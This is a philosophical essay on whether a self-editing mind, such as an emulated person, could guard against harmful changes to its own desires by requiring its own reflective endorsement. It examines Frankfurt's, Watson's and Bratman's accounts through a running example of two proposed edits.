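# Second-order desires and reflective endorsement as a check on self-modification

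## Desires about desires, and minds that could edit them

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. An alcoholic who wants a drink has a first-order desire. If she also wants not to want the drink, she has a second-order desire. The two levels can also agree. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Peter Suber (2002) discusses the alcoholic alongside a pianist who wants to play and also wants to keep that desire, or even to feel it more strongly.

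People form desires about their own desires all the time. Harry Frankfurt (2005), the philosopher whose theory made the distinction between first- and second-order desires famous, describes how we notice what we are feeling, approve or disapprove of it, and form "supervisory desires" about it. A person endorses a motive when they accept it as one they want to be moved by or judge it right to be moved by. Philosophers disagree about which state of mind endorsement consists in. Frankfurt says it is a higher-order desire; others have proposed a judgment of value, a standing policy or a verdict reached on reflection. "Endorsing attitude" is a neutral name for whichever state it turns out to be.

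Most people usually can't change a desire much by disapproving of it. A mind that ran as software might be able to delete an unwanted craving the way a programmer deletes a line of code, but it could delete its patience or its conscience the same way. One natural safeguard is the endorsement check, a rule that an edit goes ahead only if the mind's own endorsing attitudes approve it.

### The hard way and the easy way

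Someone who wants to stop wanting a drink can only work on that desire indirectly. She can build a habit, such as running at the hour she used to go to the bar, and repeat it until the craving weakens. She can see a therapist to learn what sets the craving off and how to let it pass. Or she can take a different street home, which doesn't change the desire but triggers it less often. These methods take weeks or years, and she has to keep at them even on the days when she would rather have the drink.

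Suber contrasts this hard way with "direct editing". A machine that could read and revise its own source code could always go to Alcoholics Anonymous, he remarks, but it would also have an easy way, which is to change the code that produces the craving. People mostly know what to do, since some regimens have a fair record, but they struggle to keep doing it every day. The machine could instead find it very hard to work out which changes to its code would reduce the craving. Once it knew, making them would be an immense clerical job that required no willpower.

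Changing a habit slowly, through effort, also protects the person doing it. Six months in, she has had six months to notice if she is turning into someone she dislikes, whereas a direct edit could be finished in less than a day.

Suber classifies self-modifications by their depth and by the precision of the tool. Caffeine is a shallow modification because it makes a person more alert for a few hours but leaves her underlying structure alone. Deep modifications would include putting a memory permanently beyond recall, or gaining the ability to know the number of a couple of hundred objects at a glance or to believe anything as soon as one wishes to. Drugs and surgery are crude tools, whereas reprogramming is precise, because someone who edits the code can change one value without changing the others.

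Depth and precision vary independently. Brain surgery is crude and can go deep, while a programmer can make a trivial change or a profound one with the same precise tool. Human beings have always had some crude tools that reach deep. Until programmable machines came along, nothing had a tool that was both precise and deep. (Suber declines to place education and habit on the scale. They can entrench a way of thinking so firmly that more education will not shift it, yet they cannot touch everything that surgery can.)

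Suber expects precise tools for editing minds to arrive long before precise knowledge of how minds work, because manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding them. A machine could probably work out how to enlarge its own memory. To make funnier jokes, it would have to experiment, and trial and error on one's own code is about as safe as trial and error in brain surgery. A misplaced parenthesis could do severe damage at once and leave the machine unable to understand what had gone wrong, let alone repair it. Deleting a desire looks more like improving the jokes than enlarging the memory, because there is no reason to expect a craving to sit in one labelled place.

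### People as software

Suber is writing about artificial minds, but he adds that human beings will face the same questions once their tools are precise enough. An emulated person would face them immediately, because she would have human desires and editable code. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, so an emulation of a particular person would think and act as she does, for the same underlying reasons. The technology is still far from this. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, presents the largest brain map to date, that of a male fruit fly, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

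Self-editing depends on whether a copy of a mind reproduces the causes of its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation, which does, with a simulation, which matches outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely make one up. Suppose the diarist craved praise. The language model would produce sentences about craving praise, and changing the model would change those sentences. In an emulation, some pattern in the modelled brain would have the effects that the craving has in the original, and that pattern could be edited.

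Work on small brains so far supports Suber's guess that tools will advance faster than knowledge. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the fly's wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out the exact strength of each connection, its delay and the electrical properties of the cells. A faithful emulation of a person would need such values, so the emulated person would have access to them, but she still might not know which of them make up a grudge. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem in the field, even for animals whose wiring is fully known.

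### The check as a procedure

Written out, the endorsement check has three steps:

1. Someone proposes an edit, described by what it does to the person's desires ("remove the craving for alcohol").
2. The person judges the edit by her endorsing attitudes, as they stand before any change.
3. If she approves on that basis, she makes the edit. If not, everything stays as it was.

Suber counts a change that someone else makes at one's request as a self-modification, so the same rule applies whether Ana (discussed below) makes the change herself or has a technician make it. The timing in the second step matters because approval after the fact is easy to manufacture. As Suber points out, someone who makes another person vile, and also makes him like being vile, can count on his consent afterwards.

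The procedure has an obvious gap because the person approves a description in the second step, and the change somebody makes to the code in the third may not match it. Suber imagines a machine that hopes to make itself less narcissistic but ends up willing to use violence for its own ends, a change it never endorsed. The check does little to prevent such accidents, which call for better engineering, such as trying the edit on a copy first. The cases in which the edit exactly matches its description are more interesting for philosophy.

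### Why the check appeals

Alternatively, someone else could stop the bad edits, such as a doctor, a regulator or a worried family. Suber treats this as a question about paternalism, which means limiting people's freedom for their own good, and finds that intuitions about it conflict. Most people would hold back a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, an example from John Stuart Mill. Most people would also let an 85-year-old with cancer refuse chemotherapy and die sooner. Suber doesn't resolve the conflict between these intuitions, and self-editing strengthens both. A mind that can rewrite itself has new ways to ruin itself by accident, but it also has a new kind of freedom, which an outside censor would take away.

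The endorsement check seems to avoid the need for paternalism. If an alcoholic acts on her second-order desire and stops drinking, she prevents the harm that worried the paternalists, and they have no further reason to intervene. (Suber later mostly withdraws this reassurance, because nothing guarantees that the second-order desire is the stronger one.) She is following her own standard, so nobody has to decide for her what a good character is.

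A more positive attraction is that people could become who they want to be. François Kammerer's *Self-building technologies* illustrates this with two imaginary apps. Professor Truffle sincerely believes that all races are intellectually equal and argues for it well, yet white students' questions keep striking him as smarter. He attends training sessions and tries being extra charitable to black students, but this comes across as patronizing. So he installs software that anonymizes what students send him, replaces wording that might reveal their ethnicity, and flags racially loaded phrasing in his own messages before he sends them. Emma loves her husband but gets crushes on handsome strangers, then resents her husband and picks fights that she regrets. She buys an app for her augmented-reality glasses that makes attractive faces look slightly plain.

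Kammerer argues that the apps give Truffle and Emma more control, coherence and transparency. Their behaviour follows their considered intentions more closely, their reactions stop clashing with their convictions, and their sincere reports about themselves match their actual reactions better. He holds that being a self requires these three features and comes in degrees, so he concludes that the apps make them more fully selves.

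Both apps are a refined form of avoidance, like taking a different street home. As Kammerer acknowledges, they filter what reaches the user without changing the user's bias or susceptibility. But he expects later tools to act directly on perception, emotion and thought, and he foresees deep changes to the cognitive architecture of people who upload themselves. With such tools and changes, self-building becomes direct editing of the mind.

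He adds that users need continuing control over what the glasses alter and by which rules. If a company or a state controlled the glasses, they would become instruments of subjection, even if the wearer had consented at the start. He takes the point from a story by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which people accept a company's artificial eyes because refusing would mean giving up too much, and then have no say in what the eyes show them. The endorsement check therefore has to require approval for each edit separately, because agreeing once to "improvements" is not the same as endorsing each change.

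Kammerer is also unsure whether more selfhood is always worth having, since a person with perfect control and coherence might lose some of her spontaneity and inner variety. Frankfurt similarly thinks that self-scrutiny in general impairs our capacity for "untroubled spontaneity". These worries are a fair reason to edit oneself sparingly, but they do not undermine reflective endorsement as a check, because a person who values her spontaneity and variety can refuse edits that would reduce them.

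### Ana's two edits

Ana is an emulation who works as a hospital administrator. When colleagues criticize her, she wants to retaliate. After a surgeon criticizes her budget in a meeting, she catches herself planning to give him the worst operating slots, and she wishes she didn't want to retaliate. She also craves recognition, and looks for her own name in the annual report before reading anything else. She disapproves of this craving too, because she thinks the work should matter to her more than the credit.

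She is considering two edits. Edit A deletes her desire to retaliate. Edit B deletes her disapproval of the craving for recognition but keeps the craving.

Edit A is the kind of case that makes the check attractive. Ana wishes she did not want to retaliate, and she approves the edit because of that wish. The wish remains after the edit, so if the desire to retaliate ever returned, she would object to it again for the same reason.

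Ana has a reason to want edit B. Her disapproval is unpleasant to live with, and after ten years it has not weakened the craving. Without it she would at least stop being ashamed. If she judges the edit by the disapproval itself, it surely fails, since it would leave her with a craving she thinks she should not have and no inclination to resist it. If she judges it by some other attitude, such as a wish to be at peace with herself, she might well approve. The three steps do not specify which attitude to use. She also cannot easily revisit the decision, because edit B removes the disapproval she would need to consult. If someone then offered to double the craving, she would no longer have her original reason to refuse.

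The two edits score similarly on Kammerer's three measures. Both make Ana more coherent by ending an inner conflict. Both also bring her behaviour closer to her considered wishes, though edit B does so by removing the wish that her behaviour was failing to meet. Truffle and Emma adjust their reactions to fit their convictions, while edit B adjusts Ana's wishes to fit her behaviour, and coherence alone does not favour either direction.

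Edit A uses the endorsing attitude, while edit B removes part of it. Anyone who thinks this makes A safer has to explain what gives an endorsing attitude its authority, so that Ana's disapproval should count for more than her craving when both are states of the same brain. They also have to explain what protects that attitude if it is stored in the same editable code as everything else about her.

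## Frankfurt: endorsement as a higher-order desire

Frankfurt's theory offers one explanation of why Ana's disapproval should count for more than her craving. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Frankfurt holds that people take sides among their own motives by having desires about them, and Ana's disapproval is a desire of this kind. He wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures, and he did not discuss minds that edit themselves. His theory is still a natural one to try first because it explains endorsement entirely in terms of desires, which everyone agrees people have.

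### From desires to volitions

Frankfurt uses "want" broadly. A person can want something without feeling any pull towards it, and she can be unaware of wanting it or even believe that she doesn't. She can also want it so much less than something else that the desire never affects what she does. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for a desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would move her if she acted. An intention is not a will in this sense. If Ana firmly intends to be fair to the surgeon but gives him the worst slots anyway, her will is the desire to retaliate.

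A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to become his will. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug because he thinks he would help them more if he understood the craving. The sensations that go with craving wouldn't be enough, because he wants a real inclination to take the drug. But he has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly make sure beforehand that he couldn't get any. If he were an emulation, he could get everything he wanted by installing the craving along with a block on acting on it.

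Frankfurt contrasts the physician with a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than a competing desire, to move him to act. This man must already want to concentrate, since he cannot be moved by a desire he does not have. He has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, meaning that he wants a particular desire to be his will.

Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton". He puts animals and very young children in this class, and perhaps some adults. He also includes creatures that have second-order desires but no second-order volitions, though he admits that drawing the line there is somewhat arbitrary. A wanton can plan, weigh one course of action against another and put off satisfying a desire until a better moment, but it doesn't care which of its desires is the strongest. Frankfurt also allows for partial wantonness, since an ordinary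 adult sometimes acts on a desire without a second-order volition for or against it.

A person can form second-order volitions without deliberating. Some people, for example, are kind when they want to be kind, without any effort or forethought. These volitions need not be moral or even sensible either. Frankfurt says in a footnote that someone may form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. If endorsing a motive means having a volition in its favour, a person can endorse a motive for a bad reason or for no reason.

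### The three addicts

Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants. Frankfurt says that freedom of the will is, by analogy, the freedom to have the will one wants. It is possible to have either freedom without the other. An animal may be free to run in any direction, but it has no view about which desire should make it run. A person who has lost her freedom of action without noticing can still form her will as freely as before.

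Frankfurt explains the idea with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to abstain be the one he acts on. Frankfurt says that he identifies with that desire, making it "more truly his own", and withdraws himself from the craving. This explains how he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is one of his own desires. His will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants.

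The wanton addict may have the same conflict between craving and aversion, perhaps because someone has conditioned him against the drug. Whichever desire he acts on, the other will go unsatisfied. But he has no preference about which one moves him, so he can't win or lose the struggle. He lacks freedom of the will too, but he doesn't feel its absence.

The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to strengthen it. Frankfurt's verdict on him has two parts. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Yet he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to. (Frankfurt adds that this could be true even if someone else had deliberately made him an addict.)

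Eleonore Stump sets out Frankfurt's conditions for free will in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988), a paper for which Frankfurt corrected some misunderstandings. A person must have second-order volitions, her will must not conflict with them, and she must have that will because of them. The willing addict fails only the third condition.

Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, is uneasy about calling the willing addict free in any sense. The addict may have come to like his craving because he could not resist it. Checking only whether his first-order and second-order desires match can't distinguish this case from one in which he would have chosen the craving anyway.

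Direct editing would give the unwilling addict the means he lacks to make his will match his second-order volition. He could end his struggle by deleting the craving, and he would then have the will he wants because he wants it. This is the best case for self-modification that Frankfurt's theory can supply. But he could also use the same tools to end the struggle by deleting the volition and keeping the craving, which would make him a wanton about drugs, or by reversing the volition, which would make him a willing addict.

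### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) saw no reason why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order volitions. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. She might not care whether it wins, just as the wanton addict doesn't care whether his craving wins.

If one answers that she does care because she has a third-order desire in favour of her volition, the same question arises about that desire, and so on upwards. Suppose that a desire is Ana's own only if she endorses it with a desire one level up that is also her own. Ana's mind is finite, so her desires have a highest level, perhaps the fourth. Nothing endorses her fourth-order desires, so they aren't her own and can't make her third-order desires her own. The same is true at each lower level, down to her wish to be fair to the surgeon, so by this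 rule none of Ana's desires are her own.

Frankfurt could stop the regress by letting desires at one level count without further endorsement, but he would then need a reason for choosing that level. If second-order desires can count without endorsement, it isn't clear why first-order desires can't.

Watson also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of events wrong. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should move them to act, and they often settle on something they had no desire to do until then. Ana decides that the surgeon should get a fair schedule, so she wants her desire to retaliate not to move her to act. Her volition is then a by-product of her judgment about the schedule. Watson's own theory gives the authority to such judgments of value. In his 1982 introduction to the anthology, he adds that Frankfurt tries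 to use higher-order desires to explain identification, but a higher-order desire seems to have special authority only if the person already identifies with it.

### Stopping the regress

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that the levels of desire have no limit in theory, and that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from forming ever higher-order desires. His solution was decisive commitment, which "resounds" through all the higher levels. Someone who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work may be asked whether he also wants to have that volition. He can properly reply that the question doesn't arise. Frankfurt thought it relatively unimportant whether the commitment implicitly generates endless confirming desires or makes questions about them pointless.

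Watson called this arbitrary, since a "decisive" commitment seems to mean only that the person refuses to go any higher. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, adds that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains, because a commitment that is unresolved or suspect will raise questions for a discerning observer however decisive the person feels. She says a person might lack the stamina to examine their desires further, but that doesn't give authority to the last desire they examined. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, says the solution seems makeshift. These critics seem right about the 1971 version, since Frankfurt had to show that people stop asking at a good place, not just that they stop.

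Frankfurt tried again in 1987, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. By then he accepted that a desire gets no authority just from being of a higher order. He also called his earlier account "terribly obscure" (Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*), though he denied that the commitment had ever been arbitrary. He compared this commitment to accepting the answer to a sum after checking it. Someone could go on checking forever, but at some point she adopts the answer without reservation because she expects any further accurate check to confirm it. She has no remaining conflict or doubt, so she has a reason to stop. In the same way, a person is wholehearted about a desire when she commits herself to it believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind, and this decision makes the desire fully her own.

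This is an improvement, because the stopping point now depends on whether she has any doubts left. But the comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks. A sum has a right answer, and repeated checks are evidence of what it is. If a volition is only a preference, which may rest on any basis or none, it is hard to see what an inquiry into it could get right. Learning facts could help, since Ana might lose any doubts about wanting to treat the surgeon well if she learned that his criticism was fair. But two people who agreed on all the facts could still commit themselves wholeheartedly to opposite volitions, and both could correctly expect that further inquiry would never change their minds.

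The philosopher David Velleman has a different worry, which Peeters discusses. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father. He acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, so the two feelings never mixed and kept pulling him violently in opposite directions. Velleman thinks the patient became ill by trying something like Frankfurt's remedy for inner conflict, which is to disown one of the emotions. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can withdraw from a desire and remain fully aware of it. The objection has less force against direct editing, because a deleted hatred would no longer conflict with the love.

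Wholehearted identification also may not amount to the approval that the endorsement check requires. In *Identification*, his lecture notes on Frankfurt's 1987 essay, Holton (2009) reads identification as acceptance, so someone can identify with a desire without endorsing it. A man might accept his laziness as part of who he is and still think poorly of it. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) noticed a wider change in Frankfurt's work over twenty-five years. Frankfurt first asked when a desire belongs to someone in the way that makes her open to moral appraisal, and later treated wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health, desirable in itself. Psychic health in this sense is not enough to guard against bad edits, because people can be wholehearted about terrible things.

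Decisions were a poor stopping point, since a person can make a decision without really supporting it. *The Faintest Passion* (1992) therefore drops the requirement of a decision. Instead, the person must be satisfied with the endorsing desire, which means "simply having no interest in making changes". She doesn't have to approve of her condition, believe anything about it or intend to leave it alone. She might even know that she could improve it with no net loss and have no interest in doing so.

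Frankfurt deliberately made satisfaction this undemanding. If it were a further attitude, such as approval, the person would have to be satisfied with her approval, and the regress would start again. Because satisfaction is an absence, it doesn't need endorsing. Peeters, who rejects the account, agrees that it stops the regress.

The stopping point is no longer arbitrary in the way Watson complained of, because nobody chooses it. But a person can have no interest in changing for reasons unrelated to whether her desires deserve her support. Velleman points out that depression can cause this lack of interest, and so can boredom. A depressed man who has stopped trying to resist his drinking would count as satisfied with it on Frankfurt's account.

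Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring the absence to be "reflective", meaning that it comes from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll doubts that Frankfurt can consistently add this requirement. If satisfaction requires nothing of her, the satisfied person looks much like a wanton. If it requires her to evaluate herself, it is hard to see how she could do so without judging whether to change, which Frankfurt had said she didn't need to do.

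On a more charitable reading, satisfaction follows an evaluation. Ana examines herself and finds no inclination to change anything. This would exclude the depressed man if he had never really examined himself. But Ana must have used some standard, and Watson could ask why that standard has any authority. If the answer is that she is satisfied with the standard, she must evaluate it too, which restarts the regress.

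### Ana's edits again

Edit A would delete Ana's desire to retaliate. She has a second-order volition that this desire never be her will, and she also wishes she didn't have it. The volition alone doesn't require deletion, because it would be satisfied if the desire never moved her to act. The case for deletion comes from her wish to be rid of the desire, and she has no contrary wish to keep it or to stop disapproving of it.

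She therefore endorses edit A on every version of Frankfurt's theory. She is committed to her disapproval of retaliation, has no doubts about it and isn't inclined to change it. The edit would also bring her closer to a free will by Stump's conditions, because her disapproval would be the reason retaliation no longer moved her.

This result depends on the kind of person Ana wants to be. Another administrator might wholeheartedly want to be vengeful and regret that she forgives people so quickly. She would endorse an edit that doubled her desire to retaliate, and Frankfurt's theory would support her edit as firmly as Ana's, because the theory puts no restriction on the content of a volition.

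Edit B would delete Ana's disapproval of her craving for recognition and leave the craving. The theory's verdict depends on her attitude towards the disapproval. If she were decisively committed to it, the commitment would resound through the higher levels and she would refuse the edit. But she is considering the edit because ten years of shame have worn her down. She has doubts about the disapproval, so she isn't wholehearted about it, and she has some inclination to get rid of it, so she isn't satisfied with it either. On the 1992 account, then, the disapproval loses its authority as soon as she is tempted to delete it.

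The craving gains no authority from this, because she isn't satisfied with the craving either. She has no settled endorsement in either direction, so the third step of the check leaves everything as it was. Edit B fails only because she doesn't endorse it firmly enough, not because any attitude with authority has rejected it.

That is weak protection, because a skilled editor could remove whatever still holds her back. Suppose the editor first offers Ana a small edit that makes her less restless about her own character. She might well approve it, since she would like some peace. Afterwards she still faintly disapproves of the craving, but she no longer minds whether she goes on disapproving. When the editor proposes edit B again, she doesn't resist. If endorsement requires only the absence of resistance, direct editing has let the editor manufacture it by removing the restlessness that made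 her resist.

Even genuine satisfaction doesn't lead a person to refuse edits. Frankfurt says a person can be satisfied with her condition and still find some change to it acceptable. When Ana refuses an edit, she does so because of a particular desire or disapproval. Her satisfaction means only that she has no inclination to change that attitude. Once that attitude is gone, she can be just as satisfied with what remains.

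Frankfurt's distinction between persons and wantons gives him a partial reply. After edit B, Ana would crave recognition but have no second-order volition about the craving, so she would be a wanton in that respect. Someone who cares about being a person might object to that. But the editor could avoid this objection by also making her like the craving. She would then resemble the willing addict, and if the craving faded she would try to restore it. *It's Easy Being Free* raises a related objection to theories of this type. If freedom requires only that a person's volitions agree with the desires on which she acts, she can become free by revising her volitions. That could even be the more rational choice, since volitions may respond better to reasons than cravings do. The paper concludes that freedom would then be too easy to obtain.

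*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that Frankfurt's critics often miss his aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about, not to supply a standard for judging desires. This is a fair defence of a theory of autonomy, but it doesn't give Ana the grounds she needs for refusing an edit that would leave her content.

Frankfurt might still insist on reflection, and discount Ana's verdict after edit B because her disapproval could no longer inform it. That seems right, but it assumes there was some reason to keep the disapproval, and satisfaction provided no such reason once she was tempted to drop it. Watson would look for the reason in her judgments about what is good, and Michael Bratman in her standing policies.

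## Endorsement by values, by policies and by reflection

### Judgments of value

Ana's disapproval of her craving could be just another feeling, or it could express a considered view that credit isn't worth much. Frankfurt's theory treats both alike, since either could produce a second-order volition. Watson thinks only a considered view can represent her own standpoint.

He separates valuing something, which means judging it good or worthwhile, from merely wanting it. People usually want what they value, but a woman may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. They see no merit in these acts, not even merit that other considerations outweigh. More often a person sees some value in what she wants but wants it out of proportion to that value. Ana may think a little recognition is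 pleasant and harmless, and still want it far more than she thinks it is worth.

The object of a desire doesn't show whether it is a value or a mere want. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry or because she judges that she needs the nourishment. Hunger, anger and fear produce desires that persist whatever she thinks of them, while other desires arise from her judgment of what is good. Watson takes this picture from Plato, who held that reason is a source of motivation. Hume thought that we use reason only to work out how to satisfy our passions.

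In Watson's terms, an agent has two overlapping systems. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, produces her judgments about what is best to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the two coincide. A kleptomaniac is unfree because his desire to steal operates more or less independently of what he thinks is worth doing.

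Only God, as traditionally conceived, would be completely free in this sense, because nothing moves God except his own judgment. An emulation could come closer than any human has by deleting every desire that didn't follow from her values, but it isn't obvious that she should. Watson points out that we value some activities only because we have appetites for them. If tasteless capsules supplied all our nourishment and we never felt hungry, most of us would think we had lost something. An editor who deleted every desire that arose independently of Ana's judgment would remove both her spite and her hunger.

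Values are also better candidates than desires for stopping the regress. Ana can reject one of her values only on the basis of others she still accepts. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no basis for rejecting any of them. This argument applies only to the set as a whole, so she could still reject any particular value in it.

Edit A, which would delete Ana's desire to retaliate, passes easily because she thinks the surgeon should have a fair schedule and sees nothing good in punishing him. Watson grants that an unsatisfied desire can give a person a reason by making her miserable, but only a reason to get rid of the desire, whether by satisfying it or by taking a tranquilizer or a cold shower. Direct editing is another way to get rid of it, and a more thorough one.

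Whether Ana should accept edit B, which would delete her disapproval of her craving for recognition, depends on what sustains the disapproval. Some people recoil from divorce even though they see no justification for staying married. Watson says that upbringing alone can sustain such an attitude, and he classes it with the appetites, even though the person expresses it in moral language and feels guilty when she goes against it. If Ana disapproves only because her parents taught her that wanting credit is vulgar, and she no longer sees anything wrong with it, she can delete her disapproval as she would a phobia. But Ana still thinks the work should matter more to her than the credit. If she would defend that view in a cool moment, without deceiving herself, edit B conflicts with one of her values, and she should refuse it however tired she is of being ashamed.

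This gives Ana a firmer ground for refusal than Frankfurt could, because a value is still hers even when she is tempted to drop it. Watson also warns that a desire can influence a person's judgment while it lasts. If Ana starts to think well of fame only in the week the annual report comes out, she should wait a week before editing anything.

Ana might propose a milder version of edit B that removed the shame and left the judgment. But Watson holds that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, we would have to conclude that she didn't hold it. Ana's disapproval would therefore still need to have some influence on what she does.

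The main objection is that people can act against their own value judgments, and sometimes for the better. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, discuss Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that Jim is someone else's property and that helping makes things worse. They think Huck acts freely, because his desire to help responds to good evidence of the humanity that he and Jim share. If Huck could edit himself, he might well judge his sympathy a weakness, and an endorsement check based on his values would let him delete it.

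Watson sets aside attitudes acquired through upbringing when the person's current judgment doesn't support them. Huck's belief about property may be a product of his upbringing, but he does judge that he is doing wrong, so Watson can't exclude the case this way. He would have to add that value judgments must respond to reasons. Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that a person is autonomous only if she acts on her values and they respond to the reasons available to her. That would be a better standard for Huck, but he couldn't apply it by consulting what he approves of, because he doesn't know that he fails to meet it.

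### Standing policies

Judgments of value also leave many choices open. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't measure one value against the other. He has no judgment about which choice is best, so what he stands for can't just be what he judges best. Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that a person's standpoint also includes her plans and general policies, such as policies about how to deliberate.

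A plan, in Bratman's sense, settles in advance what a person will do, and she sticks to it unless she has some special reason to reconsider. A policy is an open-ended plan for a certain kind of situation. A self-governing policy specifies which considerations to treat as reasons when deliberating and how much weight to give them. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, compares it to a hiring committee's agreement, before it has chosen anyone, to give an applicant's field a great deal of weight, to use affirmative action as a tie-breaker and to ignore rank. Ana might have a policy of giving patients' needs the most weight when she allocates operating slots and giving no weight to revenge, though she may want it as much as ever.

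Bratman himself uses the example of a policy about revenge, which he holds excludes reasoning from both "I desire revenge" and "revenge is a justifying consideration". A reviewer of his book *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that a single policy can do both, because only the first premise mentions the desire. If the reviewer is right, Ana could faithfully ignore her wish for revenge and still give the surgeon the worst slots on the ground that he deserves them.

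Bratman answers Watson's complaint about competing desires by arguing that policies tie a person's life together over time in a way that desires don't. He starts from John Locke's idea that psychological ties, such as memories, make someone the same person over time. A belief or a desire can last for decades, but persistence alone isn't a strong enough tie. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that an intention refers forward to the same agent's later intention, the one on which she will finally act. Policies extend such links across much of a life. Ana's scheduling decisions this March and next March both follow from a policy she adopted years ago. Bratman concludes that when her policies control her desires, she is the one in control, because the policies help make her a single person over time.

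This is meant to end the regress, since a policy gets its authority from what it does in a person's life and doesn't need approval from a higher level. Millgram sets out two further conditions. The policy must support its own use, as when everyone in a department supports its rule of deciding procedure by consensus. The person must also be satisfied with the policy, which for Bratman means that none of her other self-governing policies conflicts with it. Losing interest in changing would no longer be enough for Frankfurt's depressed drinker to count as endorsing his drinking. He would need a policy of treating drink as worth pursuing.

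Ana's policy on operating slots gives only modest support to edit A. As with Frankfurt's volitions, she could follow the policy without deleting the desire. But if the desire keeps influencing her decisions, she has a good reason to delete it.

Edit B looks different if policies carry the authority. Ana could lose her painful disapproval but keep a policy of giving recognition no weight, and the edit might then only benefit her. The edit is dangerous if it cancels the policy too. She would then have to ask whether any of her other commitments supports cancelling it. Perhaps she also has a policy of not tormenting herself over what she can't change. If the two policies conflict, she isn't satisfied with either, and Bratman's theory doesn't determine which of them has authority.

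### Edits that cut a plan in two

In his later work, Bratman argues that governing oneself over time takes more than governing oneself at each moment. Suppose Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother, then reconsiders and joins the Free French, although he still finds the two values impossible to compare. Each choice reflects something he cares about, but Bratman thinks this "shuffling" makes him less self-governing over time, because his later intention doesn't carry on from the earlier one. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law for good reasons does better in this respect, since her overall plan to earn a law degree continues. She still loses some self-governance over time if she could have stayed with criminal law without going against her own standpoint.

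Bratman defends this by comparing one person acting over time to several people acting together. When people share an intention, each intends that they succeed partly by way of the others' intentions, and each tries to fit her detailed plans to theirs. Someone who carries out her own earlier plan is related in similar ways to her earlier self. Her earlier self can influence her later self but not the reverse, but the same is true of successive generations who build a cathedral. Bratman rejects the idea that an earlier self strikes a bargain with a later one, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

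Edit A keeps Ana's life connected in this way. She decides to delete the desire to retaliate, and afterwards she goes on allocating slots by the same policy, with one less obstacle. Suppose she instead kept the desire and installed a block that stopped her from acting on it, even when anger had led her to favor retaliating. The block would work like the ropes when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that the Sirens couldn't lure him. Bratman classes this as successful self-management but not as self-governance, since the ropes prevented Ulysses from governing himself while the Sirens sang.

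The dangerous version of edit B ends Ana's ten-year effort to care more about the work than about the credit. Bratman allows such breaks. He accepts Sartre's thought that an old project sometimes collapses and a new one replaces it, and some broader plan of Ana's, such as running the hospital well, may continue throughout. On his theory, if she could have kept the policy and still acted from her own standpoint, the edit makes her less self-governing over time, but it may not destroy her self-governance. If an edit replaced all her plans and policies overnight, it is hard to see how it could belong to a self-governed life, even if she had sincerely approved it the evening before, because nobody would be carrying on from the person who approved it.

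Bratman's way of deciding which earlier intentions deserve loyalty has a weakness. Suppose someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that she will want more when she gets there and would later regret having more. Bratman suggests that she may also care about governing her life over time, and that this can give her a reason to keep her resolution at the party. But this concern should not commit her to every old intention. In a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's, a person gets a large reward for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin. He gets it before the time comes to drink, so going through with it would be pointless. Bratman distinguishes the cases by whether the person would later regret following through, as he would with the toxin and she would not with her resolution. But edit B would remove the disapproval from which Ana's regret would come, so her lack of regret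 afterwards would be little evidence that she had been right to go ahead.

### Whether policies speak for anyone

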